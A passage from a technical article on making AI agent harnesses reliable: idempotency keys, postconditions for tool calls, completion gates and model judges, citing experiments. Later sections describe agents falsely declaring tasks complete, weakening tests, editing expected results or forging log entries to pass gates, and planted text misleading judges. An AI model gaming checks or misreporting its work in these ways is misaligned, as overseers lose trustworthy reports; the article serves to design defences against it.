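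The harness could also renew A's lease while the model call is open. B would then never receive the task, and the conflict wouldn't arise. But if the server had lost the request, the harness would keep renewing the lease of an agent that will never get a reply, so it also needs a time limit on each call.

How much of this a builder needs depends on how much harm a double claim would do. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect data. If two agents research the same question, the user pays twice for one answer, and a simple lease is enough. If two agents import the same customers, they can corrupt the table, which justifies fencing. Even then, the token controls only which agent may write, so the database will accept the wrong file if B imports it under token 34.

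## After a tool call, how can a harness tell whether the action took effect?

Two agents that both think they hold the import can enter the same customers twice. A single agent can make the same mistake if a reply goes missing. Suppose a harness asks a payment service to charge a customer $50. The service charges the card, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the harness gets only a timeout. If it sends the request again, the customer pays twice. But the harness could get the same timeout if the request had never arrived, and then giving up would leave the customer uncharged.

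In *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, Leach distinguishes three points at which an API call can fail. The connection may never open, in which case a retry is safe. It may break while the server is working, or after the server has finished but before the reply arrives. The sender often can't tell which happened.

### Why more confirmations don't help

Two sides can't be sure they agree just by confirming what they receive, because each confirmation can also be lost. The Two Generals problem illustrates this. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy and can win only if they attack together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes an attack at nine but won't move without knowing that the proposal arrived, so the second sends a confirmation. The second won't move without knowing that the confirmation arrived, so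 the first has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

Suppose some fixed exchange of messages made it safe to attack, and the enemy captures the last messenger. The general who sent that message can't tell it was lost and still attacks. For the plan to be safe, the other general must attack too, even without the message, so the plan never needed it. By the same argument, the plan didn't need the message before it, or any of the earlier ones, so the two generals would attack together without having communicated.

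Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved a more general result. Two parties can't attain common knowledge of a fact if message delivery isn't guaranteed. Common knowledge means that both know the fact, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Common knowledge revisited* states that, as a result, neither general ever attacks under any correct plan. In lecture notes for a systems course, Dahlin points out that this is true even if every messenger gets through.

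Confirming a payment is easier than the two generals problem because the harness and the service don't have to act at the same moment. Once a confirmation arrives, the harness can tell whether the payment took effect, and the service doesn't need to be told that the confirmation arrived. Dahlin's notes accordingly move from the two generals to the solvable problem of delivering a message at least once.

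### At most once, at least once and exactly once

A harness that sends each request only once provides *at-most-once* execution. The customer never pays twice but may not pay at all. A harness that repeats the request until it gets a confirmation provides *at-least-once* execution, as long as the service eventually responds. The customer pays, but may pay several times.

In practice, "exactly once" means that the sender repeats the request and the receiver ignores the repeats, so the request takes effect only once. *Building on Quicksand* (2009) says that either the work must never start twice, or the second attempt must detect the first and do no harm. An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a customer's status to "active" is idempotent. The import would be too if the table allowed only one row per customer ID and the import tool skipped IDs already there.

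Charging $50 isn't idempotent, and a server can't assume that a second identical request is a duplicate, because the customer may owe $50 twice. Payment services therefore accept an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the client creates for one intended charge and sends with every attempt at it. If the server has already completed the charge under that key, it returns the saved result without charging the card again.

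### Four ways a response can mislead

Mansoor and colleagues tested agents against four kinds of failure. Each could affect the import:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The server has started or finished the work, but no reply arrives in time | The table holds anywhere from 0 to 1,000 rows, and the number may still be rising |
| Delayed visibility | The action worked, but a reading returns the old state | All 1,000 rows are stored, but a copy of the database that lags behind shows none |
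| Partial success | Only some of the changes took effect, perhaps with a success code | The table holds 600 rows |
| Stale conflict | Someone changed the environment after the agent last read it, so the action fails | A colleague has added a required column, and the database rejects the rows |

Retrying without checking can create duplicates in the first three cases. In the fourth, the retry keeps failing until the agent rereads the table's layout.

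### A postcondition for the import

To find out what happened, the harness needs a *postcondition*, a testable statement that must be true of the environment if the action worked. Mansoor and colleagues write it as a function *C*(*S′*) that equals 1 if the state after the action, *S′*, shows all the intended effects, and 0 otherwise. For the import into an empty table, *C*(*S′*) = 1 if and only if:

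- each of the 1,000 customer IDs in the source file appears in exactly one row
- the table has no other rows
- the spending figure in each row matches the file.

Simpler checks accept tables that would ruin the report:

| Check | 600 rows | 1,400 rows, 400 of them repeats | 1,000 rows with no spending figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one row exists | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| At least 1,000 rows exist | Fails | Passes | Passes |
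| Exactly 1,000 rows exist | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Full postcondition | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Mansoor and colleagues warn against checking only that something exists, but one of their postconditions is incomplete. An agent had to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message. The postcondition tests the customer's status and activation date but not the number of messages, so an agent that sent three would pass.

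A postcondition also has to identify the particular action. "This customer has a $50 charge" may be true because of last month's bill. The harness should attach a unique reference to the new charge and search for that reference. Someone has to write a postcondition for each kind of action.

### Verify before retrying

Their wrapper, a layer of code between the model and its tools, checks the postcondition before it repeats anything:

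1. Send the action with an idempotency key.
2. If the response is a clear success or a definite failure, return it.
3. If the response is ambiguous, wait briefly and run a read-only check of the postcondition.
4. If the check returns *true*, report success and don't resend.
5. If it returns *false*, resend the action with the same key.
6. If it returns *unknown*, go round again until the permitted tries run out, then report failure.

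The published algorithm can make a harness's record inaccurate in two ways. It accepts a clear success without checking, so if a tool returns "import complete" after importing only 600 rows, the harness records the false claim. It also returns "failure" when the tries run out, even if the last answer was *unknown* or the wrapper has just resent the action and not yet read the response. A harness should also run the check after reported successes and store "unknown" as a separate status.

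The *unknown* answer is necessary because many services keep several copies of their data. Under *eventual consistency*, all copies end up with the latest value if no new changes arrive, but a read soon after a change may return the old one. Some systems offer a stronger guarantee, *read-your-writes*, which means a client always sees its own earlier changes. This guarantee often covers only the session that made the change, so if the import tool writes through one connection and the harness checks through another, the harness may still read the old value.

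Finding all 1,000 rows therefore shows that the action took effect, but finding none doesn't show that it failed. A verifier should return *false* only if its reading is up to date and the original request can no longer take effect.

### What the wrapper achieved

Mansoor and colleagues ran 300 simulated episodes with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model. They ran each combination of two tasks, three fault levels and two methods 25 times. The agent had to activate a customer in one task and record an invoice in the other. At the high fault level, each call had a 35% chance of a timeout, a 25% chance of delayed visibility, a 15% chance of partial success and a 10% chance of a conflict. The baseline agent was instructed to retry without checking and to send no keys.

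| Task | Faults | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

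The drop in duplicates at high fault rates is too large to be chance on either task. Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction significant in every setting, but their *p*-values for customer activation are 0.0502 at the low level and 0.0622 at the medium level, both just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 100% success rates include the fifth of high-fault runs in which the wrapped agent duplicated an action. Those duplicates are odd, because a service that honoured the wrapper's keys would have ignored the repeated requests.

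A separate test, at the medium fault level and on customer activation only, compared three methods:

| Method | Success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, but never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

The success and duplicate rates add up to 100% in each row, which suggests that this test counted a duplicate as a failure. Checking without retrying did at least as well as the full method, although a gap of eight points would be only two runs in a sample of 25. The result is much clearer evidence for checking than for retrying. An agent that never retries would do worse if more requests failed to arrive.

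The baseline was also easy to beat because its models had been told to retry blindly. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) added a similar wrapper to four newer models that hadn't been given that instruction. The share of faulty runs in which every action took effect exactly once barely changed for the three stronger models, which already checked before retrying: GPT-6 Sol (79% to 78%), Claude Opus 5.5 (unchanged at 77%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (74% to 73%). It rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

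### When the first request is still on its way

Li's benchmark has six simulated services, including billing, email and a database, and compares each agent's actions with a hidden ledger of what took effect. Across 25,930 runs and nine models, the risk depended mostly on the kind of fault. The six strongest models duplicated a request in 0.5% of cases when it had taken effect and only the reply was lost, but in 56% of cases when it was still in progress and took effect later.

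Checking can't prevent the second kind of duplicate, and Li proves this by comparing two situations. In one, the request is lost and will never take effect. In the other, it is delayed and will take effect later. Until then, every check gives the same result in both. A harness that always finishes the job in the first situation must resend at some point. If the delay in the second lasts longer than that, the harness resends there too, and the action happens twice.

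The proof leaves one way out. If the service guarantees that a request takes effect within a certain time or not at all, the harness can wait that long, plus any lag in the readings, and then check. Li measured how well this works with a fixed delay of 90 seconds and with unpredictable delays of 40 seconds to two hours:

| Method | Exactly once, fixed delay | Exactly once, unpredictable delay | Average time per run, unpredictable delay |
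|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys accepted on every write and attached by the harness | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting works very well if the limit is short and known. Otherwise keys are faster and safer, because the late original and the retry carry the same key and only one of them can take effect. Keys also handle the case where the network delivers one request twice. The agent sees an ordinary success then, so it has no reason to check for a duplicate. The strongest models ended up with duplicates in 74% of those cases.

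A harness can cause duplicate actions by retrying on its own. When Li had the software beneath the model repeat timed-out requests automatically, the share of runs in which the action took effect exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the duplicate existed before the model saw any error. When a wrapper announced that it would verify before any retry, GPT-6 Sol asked a human for help less often, and duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%. In the main experiment, agents declared the task completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, so their reports cannot be relied on to reveal one.

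### What belongs in an idempotency key

A key works only if every attempt at one action carries the same key and every new action gets a different one. Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs as

*k* = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket),

where the payload is the content of the request and a time bucket is a fixed interval, such as 12:00 to 12:05. This formula can fail in both directions.

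If the harness recomputes the key for a retry, the retry may fall into the next bucket. With five-minute buckets, a first attempt at 12:04:50 and a retry at 12:05:20 would have different keys, and the customer would pay twice. A retry after 30 seconds would land in the next bucket one time in ten. The opposite error occurs when a customer wants two of the same $50 ticket and orders them separately within one bucket. Both orders produce the same key, so the service ignores the second.

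Including the agent's name or the payload in the key is also risky, particularly for agents. If another agent takes over the task after a lease expires, the name changes and so does the key. The key also changes if the model rewords an email before resending it, because the payload is different.

*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a working time-based scheme for preventing duplicate runs. In May 2026 an agent service started a run in response to a request, but an intermediate server wrongly returned an error to the sender. Eight seconds later the sender sent an identical request. The developers fixed the problem by returning the saved response to any identical request from the same sender within 30 seconds. Because this window slides rather than resetting at fixed times, a quick retry always falls inside it. But a retry after 31 seconds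 would still start a second run, and if a sender intentionally made two identical requests within 30 seconds, only one run would start.

It is safer for the harness to create a random key when it first decides on an action, save it with the task, and reuse it each time any agent attempts the action. The harness has to save the key before it sends the request, as *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025) explains, because a crash after sending could otherwise leave it with no key to reuse. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* also recommends random keys. Stripe rejects a repeated key if the request's contents have changed, so a reworded request causes an error instead of a second charge.

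If the harness leaves keys to the model, the model may omit the key or change it on a retry, which can cause duplicates. In Li's tests, retries of late requests never caused a duplicate when they reused the original key. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of the 56 retries caused one. In two other cases, the model made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates.

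Keys also expire. In version 1 of its interface, Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, after which it treats a request with that key as new. If a harness crashes on Friday and resumes on Monday from a save point just before a charge, it may charge the customer again even if it sends the same key. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, studied this problem in payment software that reprocesses recent records after a crash. The key must last longer than the longest possible gap between two attempts, which includes the outage, the restart and the time needed to clear the backlog. In Sharma's example, a 45-minute outage leads to a gap of about an hour and a half.

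Ordinary tests rarely reveal such a fault because it appears only when an outage lasts long enough. In Sharma's generated examples, testers who simulated five minutes of downtime would find 15% of the timing defects, and they would have to simulate 12 hours to find them all.

### A key doesn't tell the harness what happened

A harness can avoid charging a customer twice without knowing whether the first charge went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent harness after an action had taken effect but before the harness had recorded that it had. The full version of the harness wrote down each action before sending it, used keys, and checked unfinished actions with the target service after a restart. It produced no duplicates in 200 crash and replay tests, while simpler versions produced 117. With the service check turned off, the harness still produced no duplicates,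 but in all 100 tests of this crash it couldn't tell whether the action had happened.

Xu's harness didn't resend unfinished actions. If a service returns the saved result for a repeated key, a harness can also resend the action to find out whether it took effect. But version 1 of Stripe's API saves server errors too, so a harness that resends after one gets the same error back and has to look up the charge instead. Version 2 tries to complete the failed work when the request is resent.

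These precautions made Xu's harness about one-seventh as fast as the simplest version. On the slower of the two test machines, a typical action took 91 milliseconds longer, which hardly matters next to a model call that lasts several seconds. The harness also left an action unresolved if it could not save evidence of it, which for a payment is usually better than guessing. When Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

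### Tool calls as transactions

Databases group several changes into a transaction, which either takes effect as a whole or leaves no trace. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents' tools by sorting actions into three kinds. Reversible actions, such as inserting rows, run at once and come with an undo step. Actions that can wait, such as writing a local file, run when the transaction commits. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, are also held until the commit. Suppose a transaction imports rows and sends an email about a report. If the import fails, Atomix removes the rows it inserted and discards the email.

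The tests used GPT-4.1 on shopping tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. When 30% of tool calls failed, agents using Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects. Restoring a saved state and replaying the work reached 53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from Atomix, while six other methods reached between 0% and 7%. When the only fault was a missing reply, at a rate of 10%, Atomix scored 63%, compared with 30% for agents with no transactions.

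Atomix's advantage is clearest with irreversible actions. In 500 trials where the job failed and the email should not have gone out, Atomix sent no emails. Replaying from a saved state sent 200, and undoing earlier steps sent 400, because nobody can undo a sent email. But Atomix depends on people labelling each tool correctly. When email was labelled as reversible, Atomix sent 300.

Atomix doesn't remove the original uncertainty. The mail server's reply can still go missing when Atomix releases the email, and if a transaction contains two irreversible actions, the second may fail after the first has gone out. Atomix can also cause a new false entry, because it tells the model that a waiting email is queued, and the model may report it as sent. If the harness stores that report, the record will be wrong until the transaction commits, or permanently if it doesn't.

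*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a precondition, which must be true before the harness calls it, and a postcondition, which must be true before its result enters the record. The postcondition tests the tool's response, not the environment, so a well-formed "import complete" would pass even if only 600 of the 1,000 rows were in the table. If the response is a timeout, ToolGate discards it and leaves the record unchanged, even though all 1,000 rows may be there.

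With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 45% of the repository-management tasks in one benchmark, compared with 39% for the next best method. The benchmark scores task completion, so the gain doesn't show that the record was more accurate. It may come from choosing better tools.

### What the service has to offer

Most of these remedies require cooperation from the service at the other end:

| The service offers | The harness can then |
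|---|---|
| Idempotency keys on every action that isn't naturally repeatable | Resend safely |
| A stated minimum lifetime for keys | Stop resending before the key expires |
| A way to look up an action by its key or number | Learn the outcome without resending |
| Stated limits on how long a request can stay in progress and how far readings lag | Treat "not found" as *false* once the time has passed |
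| A separate result for each item in a batch | Resend only the 400 missing rows |

The service must also save the key in the same database transaction as the change. If it saved the charge first and crashed before saving the key, a retry would charge the card again. If it saved the key first and then crashed, it might treat a charge that never happened as done.

In the original version of Li's simulated services, only two of the eleven actions that needed a key accepted one, and Li suspects that many real services do worse. When Li changed the services so that all eleven accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of the runs with faults, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Some new standards for agents don't always require a key. ACP, a protocol for purchases by agents, requires one in its ordinary web interface, but *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that the key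 is optional when an agent uses ACP through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

If a service offers neither keys nor a reliable way to check, the harness should store the outcome as "unknown" and ask a person before repeating the action. Li's agents did better with no way to check than with a misleading one. With no way to check, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of cases and caused duplicates in 13%. When they could check only through delayed readings, they caused duplicates in 31%.

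## What should a harness require before it marks a task as done?

Every action in a task can succeed while the task itself fails. The import tool might load all 1,000 rows correctly from last year's customer file, and a check of that action would pass. A *completion gate* is a check that must pass before the harness marks the whole task as done.

### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explain where such a check belongs. Their example is a program that copies a file from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B. It reads the file on A, sends it over a network in packets, and writes it to the disk on B. Five things can go wrong:

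1. A's disk returns wrong data.
2. Software on either computer makes a mistake while copying the data.
3. A processor or its memory has a brief fault.
4. The network loses, changes or repeats a packet.
5. Either computer crashes partway through.

A designer could test the result of the transfer instead of trying to make each step reliable, which would require correct software throughout, much of it written by other people. The original file comes with a checksum, a short number computed from its contents. After the transfer, B reads its copy back from the disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. The program declares the transfer complete only if the two numbers match, and otherwise it may start again.

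Even if the network guaranteed perfect delivery, four of the five threats would remain, so the program would still need the final check. The end-to-end argument is that reliability measures in the lower layers can make the final check fail less often but can't replace it.

Programmers at MIT assumed that their network was reliable because it verified every packet on each hop between gateways, the computers that linked its local networks. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

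A tool's success code is like one of those hop-by-hop checks. Saltzer and colleagues make a similar point about the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, which confirmed each message it delivered. These confirmations were of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the target application could confirm that. In the import example, the target application is the database, and a statement from the model that the import succeeded is a self-report.

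The check should also test as directly as possible for what the user wanted. The coding agent that passed 225 tests and pushed its work to the wrong branch would have passed a check that ran the tests but failed one that looked for the change in the pull request. Saltzer and colleagues warn that identifying the ends takes care, and they call their end-to-end argument a guideline, not an absolute rule.

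If the final check on a file transfer fails, the file can be copied again without harm. But an agent may have already emailed the wrong figures when its final check fails, so a harness must also require a check to pass before each step it can't undo. In the import example, it should check the table before an agent publishes the report or deletes the source file.

Earlier checks also save work. If a network loses 1% of packets and a program can only resend the whole file, a 500-packet file arrives intact about once in 150 attempts. A program that checks each packet can resend only the lost ones. Checking each action in a long task similarly makes the task more likely to pass its final check.

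### How StateGate works

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, describe a harness with a gate after each stage of a task. It keeps two records. The agent writes the *claimed state*, its own account of its progress. Only the orchestrator can write the *authoritative state*, which determines what runs next. A validator, which is ordinary code, compares the agent's claims with files on disk. Each stage runs like this:

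1. The orchestrator starts a new agent with instructions and tools for the current stage only. The agent can't skip ahead because it has neither the instructions nor the tools for later stages.
2. The agent does the work, saves its files and updates the claimed state.
3. The validator tests the saved files against the stage's exit conditions.
4. If the files pass, the orchestrator updates the authoritative state and saves it at once, so that an interrupted run can resume from there.
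5. If they fail, the orchestrator adds a list of what is missing to the prompt and runs the stage again.
6. If the stage still fails after a set number of retries, the run stops and reports failure.

For the import, the list in step 5 could contain the IDs of the 400 missing customers. An agent can act on those IDs more easily than on a message that the task is incomplete.

The validator can run four kinds of test: reading a field in a file, checking that the run is in a permitted state, counting files or items, and searching the log for calls to tools the agent wasn't allowed to use.

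StateGate also tests its own gates. It damages simulated files on purpose and confirms that the right gate reports an error, which exposes gates that would accept anything. Builders of other harnesses can do the same before relying on their import check, by running it on a table with 600 rows.

### What one security audit can show

Huang and colleagues compared StateGate with three other setups on one task, finding a hidden flaw that let users bypass a login check. The agent had to decompile Java files into readable code and then analyse them. The first setup used a single long prompt. The other two used LangGraph, a framework that arranges an agent's steps as a graph, one with gates between stages and one without. Even with gates, the LangGraph setup relied on the agent's own report to determine whether the work inside a stage was complete.

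| | Single prompt | LangGraph, no gates | LangGraph, gated | StateGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 34.7 | 55.1 | 79.8 | 66.5 |
| Java files decompiled | 6 | 0 | 25,232 | 178 |
| Java files analysed | 6 | 0 | 19 | 178 |
| Flaw found | No | No | No | Yes |

The gated LangGraph agent decompiled the file with the flaw but never mentioned it in its report. It had produced a huge number of files and analysed fewer than one in a thousand. A gate that counted analysed files could have stopped this run, which would have passed a count of decompiled files.

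The comparison gives one result for each of four setups on one task. If all four had the same chance of finding the flaw and exactly one found it, there would be a one in four chance that it was StateGate. StateGate also restricts the agent's instructions and tools at each stage, so the result doesn't show how much of its success came from checking files instead of trusting reports. Its 100% analysis rate is weak evidence too, because the single-prompt agent also analysed every file it had decompiled, and it had decompiled only six.

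Huang and colleagues also offer a proof. If a run has *m* required transitions between stages, and each judgment by the validator fails with probability δ, they give the chance of completing all the transitions as

(1 − δ)^*m*.

This doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. They assume that the chance of the model following each instruction it has to remember falls towards zero as the context grows, so a run controlled by instructions alone eventually fails.

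The formula equals 100% only if the validator never errs. With an error rate of 1% and 20 transitions, it gives 82%. The proof counts a transition as complete when the validator accepts it, so a validator that accepted everything would score 100%. The formula also has no term for an agent that can't do the work, although StateGate's procedure stops with a failure in that case. The design guarantees that a run can't enter a new stage until the validator has accepted the previous one, but whether the work is correct depends on what the validator tests.

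### Completion hooks in Claude Code

Claude Code users can add a simpler gate with the `TaskCompleted` hook, which is usually a short script. According to Anthropic, it runs when an agent marks a task as completed or when a teammate finishes its turn with tasks still in progress. If the script exits with code 2, the task stays open and the harness sends the script's error message to the model. For the import, the script could compare the table with the source file and print the IDs of the missing customers.

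The hook runs for every task, so the script has to work out which check each one needs. It receives the task's ID and title, and sometimes a description. A model may have written the title, so a script that looks for the word "import" will skip the check if the lead has named the task "Load clients". A second hook, `TaskCreated`, can prevent this by rejecting tasks whose titles don't follow a fixed format.

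The check itself can also fail. Some Claude Code hooks call a tool on an outside server, and if that server isn't connected, Claude Code logs an error and continues. A completion check built this way would let the task close unchecked. A script that exits with code 2 whenever it can't reach the database is safer, because that code stops the task from closing.

Newer models don't have the task tools by default, so there may be no task status for the hook to check. Their users can install a `Stop` hook, which runs when the main agent finishes responding and can make it keep working. Claude Code ends the turn after eight consecutive continuations, but the count restarts whenever the agent calls a tool. This limit prevents an endless loop when the agent can't meet the condition, but it also lets a run end without passing the check, so the script should save its last result where later programs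 can read it.

### Can a second model judge the work?

Some builders use a second model to decide whether the work is finished. VentureBeat describes an agent that stopped before it had compiled several pieces of its code, a mistake that took days to catch. The article presents Claude Code's `/goal` command as a remedy because the command separates doing the task from judging whether it is done.

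In Claude Code, a user of `/goal` types a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". Each time the agent finishes a turn with no background work running, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which returns one of three results: met, not yet met, or impossible to meet. The third result lets a run end without a false claim of success when the task is impossible. Copilot's fixed reminder to keep working doesn't allow this.

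The evaluator runs no commands and reads no files, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. If the import tool returned "600 of 1,000 rows inserted", the evaluator can detect the problem even if the agent missed it. But if the tool returned "import complete", the evaluator has the same misleading evidence as the agent.

Repeated judgments also give an unreliable evaluator more chances to end the run too early. Suppose it wrongly accepts unfinished work 2% of the time, and its errors are independent. Over 30 turns, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%.

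Advani tested how well models detect false success in tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Five models read transcripts of runs in which the agent had either succeeded or falsely claimed success, and rated how likely each run was to have failed. Advani scored the models by AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure rating than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

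| Judge | AUROC with the full transcript | Best AUROC with any prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 |

The other prompts left out the agent's closing message, left out everything the agent had written, supplied a checklist, or asked the judge to go through the run turn by turn. Three of the judges also saw the benchmark's task specification, which raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632.

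Confident language misled the three judges that Advani examined. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs with a confident closing message than for runs in which the agent admitted failure. Such a judge partly repeats the agent's self-report. Removing the closing message helped Sonnet more than any other change, but its score was still poor at 0.640, so the closing message wasn't the only problem.

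A simple classifier scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and learns from labelled runs which of them tend to accompany false success. It had an advantage over the judges, which received no labelled examples. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to 0.67–0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, a version of the classifier recovered to 0.79–0.83.

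The classifier is useful for choosing which runs to inspect. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The best judge caught only 13%, and 58% of its flags were correct. But nearly half of the runs in the judge's test set were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. At that lower rate, the judge would catch about 15% of the false successes, and only about one in ten of its flags would be correct.

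Neither method is reliable enough to decide whether a task is done. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both the classifier and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. For high-stakes work, he recommends checking the environment directly.

Advani also reports that judges scored no higher than 0.54 on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps. That result is weak evidence about whether models can judge completion, because every run in the test had failed. A judge that correctly marked them all as failures with equal confidence would have scored 0.5.

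The judges in these tests are older than today's best models, and they could read only the transcript. Judging is easier when a program has already gathered the evidence, such as the list of unopened files in Smyth and colleagues' study. Claude Code also has an experimental kind of hook that starts a subagent, which can read and search files before deciding. Such a judge could open the published report instead of relying on the agent's description of it.

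### Why several judges may count as one

Taking a majority vote among several models seems safer than asking one. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies how a group can agree when some members may send false or conflicting messages. In the problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who compare what they received. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the one he sent.

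With unsigned messages, at least 3*m* + 1 generals are needed to cope with *m* traitors, so three generals can't cope with even one. Suppose a lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. A fourth general solves the problem, because each loyal lieutenant can then take the majority of three values.

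If a harness collects every verdict itself, no judge can report different verdicts to different parties, so it needs only 2*m* + 1 judges for the correct ones to outvote *m* faulty ones. This assumes that no more than *m* judges are wrong at once. If the judges are three similar models that all make the same mistake, *m* is three and they vote unanimously for the wrong verdict.

Lamport and colleagues also point out that a vote can't correct a faulty input. Their method makes all working processors use the same value, but that value may be meaningless. Likewise, three judges who read "import complete" in the same transcript may all accept an import of 600 rows.

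Researchers estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides with the formula

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *n* is the number of judges, and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The judges count as *n* independent judges if their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), and as one judge if they always make the same errors (*ρ* = 1).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. It was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member (71.8%). All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but would have been expected to all be wrong on fewer than one if their errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were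 wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed.

More capable judges don't necessarily make errors that are more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. On one set of questions, the three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. The majority was wrong 6.7% of the time, compared with the roughly 2% expected if their errors had been independent. On a second set, about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, while the judges averaged 71%.

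Adding weaker judges can help because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models, the effective number of judges on the first set rose from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone had reached 93.3%, so a more independent panel isn't always more accurate.

Neither study asked models to judge whether an agent had finished its work, and correlations could be higher or lower on that task. For the import, a row count would probably add more evidence than a fourth opinion on the same transcript.

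### Who must be unable to write what

A model may follow instructions planted in a web page or file, which can change what it reports. A judge that reads the same transcript may follow them too. A fixed query that counts rows doesn't interpret the text, so planted instructions can't make it count 600 rows as 1,000.

An agent can also defeat a gate by changing what the gate reads. Suppose the completion script compares the table with the source file, and the agent can edit both. If the import stops at 600 rows, deleting the other 400 customers from the source file would make the check pass. The agent could do this unintentionally if it removed the rows as "invalid" to fix an import error. The harness can prevent this by comparing the table with its own copy of the file, saved before the run started.

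| What the gate relies on | Who must be unable to change it | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The task's confirmed status | Every agent | An agent marks its own work as done |
| The tests and the validator's code | The agents whose work they check | An agent weakens a test until it passes |
| The expected result, such as the original customer file | The agents whose work it measures | An agent changes the target to match its work |
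| The log of tool calls | Everyone except the harness | An agent adds a record of a check that never happened |
| The judge's instructions | The agents, and any page or file they read | Planted text tells the judge to accept the work |

The requirement in the last row is the hardest to enforce. A harness can keep the judge's instructions in a separate message, but the judge must still read the agent's work, which may contain planted text.

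Claude Code has some of these protections. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, and Anthropic says it treats an approval relayed by another agent as untrusted. Hooks can send the classifier notes about a tool's result. Anthropic warns developers not to copy untrusted text into those notes, because the classifier treats them as information from the application. Administrators can also install hooks that users' settings can't disable.

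A guide by Anthropic includes another hook, which blocks edits to a list of protected files. A user could add the tests to that list, but the hook runs only before calls to the editing tools, so a shell command could still change them. The tests are safer where the operating system denies the agent write permission, or on another machine.

StateGate protects the authoritative state from the agent, but the agent still writes the files that the validator examines. Huang and colleagues argue that faking these files would take too much effort to be worthwhile. That depends on what the gate checks, since an agent could pass one that only counts analysis files by writing 178 nearly empty ones. A stricter gate would also search the harness's tool log to confirm that the agent had opened each source file.

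### What a gate can't test

Before they move a requirement from the prompt into a gate, Huang and colleagues ask four questions:

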